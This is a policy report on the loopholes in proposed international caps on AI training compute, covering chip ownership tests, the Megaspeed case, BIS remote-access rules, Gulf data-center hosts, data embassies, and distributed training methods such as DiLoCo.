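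An ownership threshold would catch some buyers that the headquarters test might miss. For example, a joint venture based in Malaysia, with several Chinese and Malaysian shareholders, may have no single ultimate parent. But buyers could easily avoid the threshold by keeping the combined Chinese stake at 49%.

BIS (2025) suspended the 50% rule from November 10, 2025, through November 9, 2026. The rule came back into force the next day unless BIS extended the suspension.

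### Megaspeed's disputed ownership

Both ownership tests depend on knowing who the owner is, which has been hard to establish for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has imported about 136,000 of these chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by the Thai newspaper Thairath. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

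Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group 7Road. According to Thairath, 7Road sold the subsidiary in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed, and her company sold it that November to a Singapore shell company, Swiftdata. Business filings show that Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed and that the only listed officers of both companies are two Singapore citizens, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

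On paper, Megaspeed has been Singaporean since late 2023, so it would not count as Chinese under the headquarters test. But its formal records may not have shown everyone with influence over the company. Media reports say Huang stopped being managing director when Swiftdata took over, yet she was chief executive when American investigators interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. Singapore's government has described her as a former chairwoman and one of the company's key controllers. These details come from The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

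The accusations against Megaspeed go well beyond what anyone has established. In a letter to the commerce secretary, US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) described the case as one of chips diverted to China through shell companies and subsidiaries. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) confirmed that the two departments were investigating the company. The table shows where things stood in late November 2026.

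| Claim | Position |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Alleged. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful. |
| Megaspeed broke US export controls | Under criminal investigation in the United States, with no charges announced. |
| Huang committed offenses connected with false declarations about server purchases | Singapore police found insufficient evidence. |
| Huang knowingly gave inaccurate information that played down her role | Singapore police gave her a warning, which is not a conviction. |
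| Megaspeed and six other people broke Singapore law | Under investigation in Singapore. |

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people in a separate case about servers with Nvidia chips. The latest to be charged, a company director, faces 41 charges of fraud involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Another man facing fraud charges in Singapore allegedly helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026).

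Whether Megaspeed broke US law depends on what happened to the chips and who controlled the company. Sending the chips to China without a license has been illegal since October 2022. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was a company based in China, its purchases have needed licenses since November 2023, even if the chips never left Malaysia and Indonesia. But that rule depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, so it may not cover a Singapore company controlled by an individual Chinese citizen. If the owners were Singaporean and the company's Chinese customers only used the chips over the internet, Megaspeed needed no license for that before November 2026.

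Singapore's position resembles that of a country outside a compute cap. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. Its officers also joined American agents in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. A country that never joined a cap might punish a company for lying about who would use its chips, even if the training was legal there.

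The investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half its rated speed could pass even the loosest proposed limit on a training run, 10^27 FLOP, in less than eight months. An investigation this slow could lead to punishment for the owner of a forbidden cluster but would probably not stop the training.

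### Renting the chips legally

A Chinese company that rents chips does not need to hide anything about ownership. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and repeated this view in 2014. No chip crosses a border when a customer in Shenzhen sends a job to a data center in Osaka, so a company that could not buy a chip could still pay to use one.

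Chinese companies took advantage of this. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Tencent made a much larger deal, worth $1.2 billion, for 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. Neither the headquarters test nor the destination test applied to that deal, because the provider was not Chinese and the chips were not going to China.

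Nvidia rates a B200 at about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which makes about 36,000 TPP. The whole rental therefore comes to:

15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million TPP, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents

A cluster of that size running at half its rated speed would take about a week to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the limit Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

Many in Washington saw the rental market as a loophole. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import chips. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*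 (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says the bill would extend existing controls to remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since November 19, regulates the movement of chips according to who will use them. It leaves the older view of cloud services partly in place. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule is not an outright ban. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

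**The threshold.** Compute is significant above 12 million aggregate TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s

The table compares this with Tencent's rental. The times assume that the chips run at half their rated speed.

| | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | about 760 | 30 days | 10 months | 84 years |
| Tencent's rental | about 34,000 | 16 hours | 7 days | 22 months |

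Tencent's rental is 45 times the threshold. Without a license, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to exceed the strictest proposed cap in a month, though it would take most of a century to exceed the loosest one. A treaty with a strict cap would need a much lower threshold for reporting rentals.

It is not entirely clear whether the total combines the compute of different customers. BIS's summary refers to compute for "an entity" with headquarters in one of the listed countries, while the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers would be over the threshold only if it has to add the ten rentals together.

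**Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to a single site or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including through digital links. Suppose a provider has five linked sites and rents 300 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they provide 23.7 million and need a license.

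This closes the simplest way of splitting a cluster, but only if the sites are connected. A company could still rent from unrelated providers and stay under the threshold at each. To match its Japanese deal this way, Tencent would need 45 separate data centers, which would be expensive and conspicuous. A smaller project might need only three or four. By contrast, a large cloud provider that balances work across all its regions might have to count all its Chinese customers worldwide toward one total. Morrison Foerster advises providers to consider separating the compute that serves these customers.

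The rule also covers compute that reaches a Chinese company through someone else. For example, a chip supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center rents to a reseller in Thailand whose customer is Chinese. Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must therefore check their customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. "Persons" includes individuals, while the headquarters test refers only to companies.

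A data center might import chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese laboratory. The owner, operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. BIS has some basis for requiring this, because its regulations already treat a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. A compute cap would need a similar provision, since a cluster that is lawful when it opens could host a forbidden training run a year later.

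Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Filing an application in time is not enough, so an operator depends on how quickly BIS decides. BIS can stop the operator from getting new chips, though it cannot easily switch off those already in Japan.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see on online shops and social media, are exempt from the license requirement. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Tencent runs social media services, so some of the computing power it rents may qualify. But a customer could later use the same chips to train a language model, so a provider that relies on the exemption would have to start monitoring what its customer runs.

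Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia would have needed licenses under this clause, so officials could have questioned its ownership before the chips arrived. The rule also restored license requirements for a larger group of countries that includes the Gulf states.

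**Foreign-made goods.** American controls usually do not cover a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts. This exception does not apply if the exporter knows that the product is for a data center covered by the rule, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by putting a controlled chip into a foreign server. BIS also made it harder for chip designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories if the designers are in countries subject to license requirements. Otherwise, a Chinese company might avoid the need for Nvidia chips by having a subsidiary in a third country design a chip and send the design to Taiwan to be made.

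BIS will watch for governments that tolerate companies evading the rule. The responses it lists include restricting imports from the country, adding license requirements for chips, and lowering the country's status in the export-control system. It can also blacklist foreign companies or people involved. The rule does not define tolerance or commit BIS to act, which gives BIS room to bargain but leaves host countries unsure what they have to do.

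Under this rule, the United States tests for location, owner and user. A sale that meets any one of these tests needs a license, and the United States backs each test by threatening to cut off access to American chips.

### Objections and doubts about enforcement

Industry's first complaint is about economic cost. Before the rule appeared, American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* predicted that restrictions on remote access would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. Providers abroad could lose large contracts that were legal when they signed them. In a press release, BIS (2026) presented the change as a way to treat remote access more like physical shipments. This answers the charge of inconsistency well, since a company can train a model as well on rented chips as on chips it owns. However, it does not show that the rule's benefits exceed its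 costs, and BIS's announcement does not estimate the benefits or the costs.

Companies can also question whether BIS may apply the rule to data centers already operating. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS had told the industry in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that cloud access was not an export, and the House passed a bill to give BIS authority that many people thought it lacked. BIS can reply that it has always controlled the chips themselves, and that the new rule only adds a condition about their use. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips a company installed years ago.

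Enforcing the rule is harder because a provider may have only its customer's word for who is behind an account, and the Megaspeed case suggests that company records can reveal little. A small provider that wants the business has no reason to look closely. Large rentals are hard to disguise because few companies can pay for 15,000 chips, but a customer could split its orders among several resellers, using a different name on each contract.

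The threat of losing future chips also deters some operators more than others. A cloud company that plans to keep growing needs each new generation of Nvidia chips and has good reason to obey, but a shell company set up to own one cluster for one training run already has what it needs. This weakness would matter more under a compute cap than under export controls. The United States wants to slow Chinese AI over many years, so cutting off an offender late still helps. A cap on training runs fails as soon as someone completes a forbidden run.

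BIS officials may find the complicated rule harder to interpret because they did not draft it. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," the fellow told Stan. The Treasury does, however, have experience in tracing ownership, because it has long applied its financial sanctions to companies half owned by listed people or firms.

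The United States also sells some advanced chips to China directly. To qualify for a license under a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China increases the supply of high-end chips there and makes enforcement harder. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia might be able to buy similar ones for use at home. A government that relaxes its controls for commercial reasons will have more trouble persuading Singapore or Malaysia to bear the cost of enforcing them, though Washington can answer that it decides on each license in both cases.

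The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still change the threshold or the definition of linked sites. The first real test will come on February 17, the deadline for every data center abroad that serves large Chinese customers to have a license or give up the business. Operators that do neither risk being caught by BIS.

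## Gulf states as hosts of foreign AI clusters

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the best-documented examples of states that have set out to host other countries' AI clusters on a large scale. Neither is a compute haven today, because no cap exists and both governments have accepted American security conditions in return for chips. The United States can set such conditions because most countries that want large data centers need American chips. The Gulf states' experience shows that a haven would need electricity, money, tens of thousands of chips, people to run them, and a government that can resist pressure from the parties to a cap.

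### What the hosts offer

American developers are looking abroad partly because building at home has become harder. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects worldwide. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* also points to slow permitting in the United States, and argues that cheap, abundant energy is making the Gulf states indispensable to AI's expansion.

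The Gulf's other advantage is capital, which AGSI traces to decades of surplus oil and gas revenue. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should cost $30 billion, and few countries of the UAE's size could help finance that.

The Gulf's advantage in speed is less certain. Its rulers can approve a site without much local opposition, but the Carnegie Endowment finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. Power is also limited. At full capacity, the campus planned in Abu Dhabi could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

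### Megawatts announced and megawatts running

The Abu Dhabi campus is the largest of these projects. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it in May 2025 as a 5-gigawatt site with a 1-gigawatt first phase, now called Stargate UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In mid-November of that year, a paid press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described them as "supposed to be live this year".

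The main builder in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Customers are already using some of its AMD chips, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain also plans to add up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts that at about 27,000 chips, and the first are due in the last quarter of 2026. The American company xAI has announced a 500-megawatt site, which was still under construction in spring 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*.

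The table leaves out older cloud data centers. The Saudi rows overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Project | Running at last report | Next stage | Announced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | None confirmed | 200 MW, due in 2026 | 5,000 MW |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Some, amount not stated | Up to 250 MW from 2027 | Up to 1,000 MW by 2030 |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | None confirmed | First chips in late 2026 | Up to 84 MW |
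| xAI in Saudi Arabia | None | No date | 500 MW |
| Humain's overall target | Not stated | 1,900 MW by 2030 | 6,600 MW by 2034 |

The overall targets come from *Nowhere to hide*, in the newsletter powershiftchronicles, which warns that Gulf targets have often slipped. *Nowhere to hide* takes 250 megawatts as the realistic Saudi figure for 2026 because Humain has a financing framework of up to $1.2 billion for about that much. At Abu Dhabi's price, that capacity would cost $7.5 billion, so the framework could pay for buildings and power equipment but not for most of the chips. In September, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that Humain was seeking another $2.5 billion from investors.

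Even the first 200-megawatt stage in Abu Dhabi would be large enough to exceed every proposed cap. It could power about 200,000 H100-equivalents at about one kilowatt each. Running at half their rated speed, these chips would pass 10^27 FLOP, the loosest proposed limit on a training run, in about 116 days. The full one-gigawatt site would take about 23 days.

### The terms of the chip licenses

American officials worried from the start that chips in the Gulf would end up serving China. G42 responded by promising to drop its Chinese suppliers and refuse business with companies under US export controls. The newsletter Transformer calls this arrangement "conditional compute sharing". The UAE government later agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*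 (2026).

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the first large approvals on November 19, 2025, allowing G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, treats the approvals as part of a "Compute Diplomacy" in which Washington uses chips to build alliances.

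American companies also have a large role in running and using the sites. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has set aside 50 of its 84 megawatts of new Nvidia computing capacity for an unnamed American customer.

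The US then made its terms much looser for the UAE. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies receive AI chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. The UAE was the first Arab country to receive this trusted export status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). It is unclear how much of the exemption survived the remote-access rule of November 2026, which restored license requirements for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states.

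Critics suspect that private interests influenced the July decision. The same rule promised favorable review of applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. Nobody has shown that the payment affected the rule, but the dispute illustrates a weakness of relying on one government's licenses to enforce a cap. A host could win better terms through investment or diplomacy without changing how it uses the chips.

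None of these terms works as a cap, since an American company that obeys them can still train a model of any size in Abu Dhabi.

### Data embassies

In a data embassy, a host state lets another country's law govern data or servers on the host's soil. Estonia created the first under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. It keeps copies of important state records in a Luxembourg data center, and local officials need Estonia's permission to enter its area, as they would to enter its embassy. In 2018 Bahrain extended the idea to private customers with a law that can place a foreign customer's cloud data under the law of the customer's home state.

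Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a broader version, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025 and took public comments until mid-May. It appears still to be a draft. It describes three kinds of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government has a data center for its own use, under its own law and an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the data center and serves customers there under the foreign country's law, again with an agreement between the two governments.
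- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved.

These arrangements could undermine counting by location, which works best when the state hosting the chips also controls how they are used. Suppose Saudi Arabia joins a compute cap and country X does not, and a laboratory from X trains a forbidden model in an extended hub near Riyadh. The cap counts the cluster toward Saudi Arabia and requires the Saudi government to stop the run. But X's law, which contains no cap, applies inside the hub, and Saudi Arabia's agreement with X may keep Saudi inspectors out.

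In the reverse arrangement, where X has joined the cap and Saudi Arabia has not, X's law could apply the cap in the hub, and X's inspectors might have a right of entry that they would otherwise lack. A virtual hub is harder to judge, because the foreign law covers only the customer's content. Saudi officials could presumably still count the chips and measure their power use, but they might not be allowed to see records of what the customer trained.

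Parties to a cap could agree never to exempt a data center from inspection, whatever law governs the data in it. A host also keeps physical control of the data center. Saudi Arabia, for example, could cut the power to a hub even if its agreement with the guest forbade this, although it would then struggle to attract other guests.

### What the host can threaten and what it can lose

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes how bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to its host government once the investment is made. An oil company can demand generous terms before it drills. After that, it cannot move the wells, and the government can demand a larger share. By 1980, Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of Aramco, its American-founded oil company. A $30 billion cluster gives a host similar leverage, since the police can seize the building and the chips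 inside.

Unlike an oil well, an AI cluster soon needs new hardware to stay competitive, so the host has to bargain again with each generation of chips. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks describes Saudi interest in a compute exchange that would influence long-term prices as OPEC does for oil. The comparison overstates Saudi Arabia's leverage, because the country has its own oil but gets its AI chips from Taiwanese factories and needs American permission to do so.

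A Gulf government can also threaten to turn to China for customers and chips. That probably helps it in talks with Washington, but China has few chips to spare, and the threat would be much weaker if China joined the cap.

Cutting off replacement parts would weaken a cluster slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days and memory faults another 72 times, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year:

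(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 0.09

At that rate, more than 80% of the chips would still work after two years without spares, though power and cooling equipment could fail sooner. Losing software updates would matter less during a single run, since the installed software would keep working. An American operator could withdraw its engineers at once. But the UAE has people who have trained large models, including the Falcon series, so it might manage without foreign staff, though perhaps less efficiently.

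Security is a more immediate weakness. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Officials now plan to spread the rest of the campus across the country and may build parts of it underground, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times. G42, however, says work is progressing as planned. A Gulf state that defied a cap backed by Washington would risk losing its main protector while hosting a cluster that its enemies had already threatened.

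The UAE would also have money at stake. Freifeld reports that Emirati direct investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, more than 30 times the cost of Stargate UAE, and Washington could freeze some of it. Each side therefore holds valuable assets belonging to the other, but the UAE has far more to lose.

### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

The United States could also discourage foreign clusters by penalizing the American companies that build them. In September 2026, Trump urged Google to reconsider a large investment in Finland, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). On November 20, he promised a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data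 centers overseas* (2026).

Trump gave no rate, scope or start date for his proposed tax on US companies that build data centres abroad, and said he had not yet told his officials. The White House repeated his remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). The tax appears to have remained a threat. Trump would probably need Congress to pass it, though he could penalize companies in other ways, such as by refusing export licenses. A broad tax would conflict with his administration's decision in July to make it easier for Amazon and xAI to send chips to the UAE.

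A tax on foreign compute that counted data centers by owner would fall on an American company that built its own cluster in Abu Dhabi, but perhaps not on one that rented the same chips from G42. Companies would then have a reason to rent, and a compute cap that also counted by owner would assign fewer of the clusters to the United States. The tax would have to cover rentals as well to remove that incentive.

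### Which states could hold out

To remain a haven for years, a state needs its own supply of advanced chips and enough military and economic strength to withstand sanctions. Apart from the United States, only China comes close to having both, and a cap without China would have larger problems than havens. Russia has energy and a nuclear deterrent but would depend on imported or smuggled chips, so its clusters would fall further behind each year.

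A rich state like the UAE probably could not hold out that long, and it would have little reason to try. No plausible fee from a developer would make up for lost American protection, frozen investments and an end to chip deliveries. Its government might give in within days, as the tax havens did in 2009. The danger is greater if a host already has the chips and decides that one model is worth those losses, perhaps because it expects the model to bring a decisive military or economic advantage. With a 200-megawatt cluster, it would have to resist for about four months to exceed the loosest proposed limit.

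Poorer states could not finance a cluster of that size, though a developer could bring its own money and generators. The host state might tolerate the project until other governments pressured it or its grid ran short of power, as Kazakhstan's did.

Under a strict cap, a host would hardly have to resist, because other governments could not agree on a response in time. The same 200 megawatts of chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day and 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

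## Training runs split between sites and countries

A developer that finds no country willing to host a whole forbidden cluster could divide the work among several countries. Each site might then hold too few chips to exceed a per-facility limit, and each government would see only part of the project. Whether this works depends on how well chips hundreds of kilometers apart can train one model.

### Why chips usually sit together

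During training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each of the model's weights should change, combine these updates and start on the next batch. They exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each update contains a number for every weight, so it is as large as the model. Cables inside a data center can carry more than 400 gigabits per second, whereas a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second.

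Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if someone trained a model with 671 billion parameters (another word for weights) over home connections in the ordinary way. The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second = about 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days = about 5,000 years

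Large companies can get around this by laying their own fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes 23 hypothetical sites in the eastern United States, joined by a network of 4,800 km of cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and training would take at most 5% longer. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested split training on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

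Companies that split training runs between sites have a lawful reason to do so, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power to one campus. So inspectors who found a group of linked sites could not assume that the owner was evading a cap.

### Exchanging updates less often

Without private fiber, the sites have to communicate less. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers published in 2023:

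1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, H.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference to the others, usually in compressed form.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site begins the next round from the updated model.

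For R sites, with θ for the old shared weights and θ_r for the weights at site r after its H steps, the update is:

new θ = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ(θ − θ_r)

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1 and there is no compression, the new model is the average of the sites' models.

With DiLoCo, sites communicate once every H training steps instead of at every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" reports only a small loss in performance with H as high as 500. Compression reduces the traffic further.

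The price is wasted computing. While the sites work alone their copies drift apart, and an average of diverging models is worse than one model that saw all the data. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, N sites need this many times the compute of a single site to produce an equally good model:

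1.5^(log N ÷ log 8)

That is 1.8 times for 20 sites and 6 times for 10,000. The extrapolation is crude, and the loss seems smaller for larger models.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B is the largest training run researchers have described that used the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, which kept their chips busy 94.5% of the time. Compression shrank each update more than 146-fold.

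The finished model performs about as well on standard tests as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B. However, the two models differ in their training data as well as in how the chips were connected.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo that tolerates breakdowns. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and it matched training in a single data center, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

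The table compares the training compute of models trained over the internet with that of frontier models. The figure for Consilience uses the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet, up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
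| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | about 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet, 160 or more B200s at full strength | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Company data centers | not public | about 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Company data centers | not public | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Company data centers | not public | under 10^26 |

The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, but most of this year's Claude models used at most about 200 times as much. A day after Kaplan's article appeared, a LessWrong forum user argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the article was bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, because small unmonitored clusters may soon be enough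 for dangerous models. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more.

Training runs over the internet have grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, and frontier runs have recently grown by about 5 times a year. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that the small companies behind them can gather that much hardware this decade. The big companies keep concentrating their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

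Under a cap, a training run should be compared with the limit rather than the frontier. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would forbid training, and one more year of twentyfold growth would bring an internet run to about 10^25. But with eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, every participant in Covenant-72B would have exceeded the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored site.

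### What a split does to a limit

At a single site, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. If it were split into 20 sites of 5,000 chips, the size that Scher and Thiergart worry about, it might need 305 days with private fiber. With DiLoCo over slower links, the sites would still perform 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days, but by the crude formula above, their model would only be as good as one trained at a single site with 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. They would need about 520 days to match a model trained at a single site with 10^27 FLOP.

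A delay of that size would not deter a committed developer. Suppose the agreement forbids more than 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site and more than 30,000 in a country, and the developer puts five of its 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips, in each of four countries. Each country then hosts 25,000 chips, so the project breaks neither limit, although its total of 100,000 chips is more than three times the national limit.

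Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run to stay under a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting bank deposits so that each stays below the amount a bank must report. US law makes splitting deposits for this purpose a crime even if the money was obtained legally, and an agreement on compute could likewise forbid compute structuring. Prosecutors would have to prove why a company divided a run, which would be difficult when companies also spread their sites to find electricity.

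### When no state is responsible for the whole run

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates many sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in overall charge. In a distributed run, the coordinating organization's home state can at least order the organization to stop.

A joint venture can blur responsibility for a training run without any unusual technology. In a hypothetical case, a company in state C supplies the code and another in state D supplies the data. Each owns half of a venture that is registered in state E, holds the model's weights, and rents chips in states A and B. Counting compute by location divides it between A and B. Counting by owner assigns it to the companies that own the chips, which may know nothing about the model. Counting by user assigns it to the venture in E,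 because neither parent company controls the venture alone, but the venture may have only an address there. Each of the five governments could truthfully say that most of the project is outside its territory.

Divided control also makes a run harder to stop. In the basic version of DiLoCo, every site has a full copy of the model. If four equal sites are training and one country closes the site on its soil, the other three still have the weights, and the remaining work takes a third longer.

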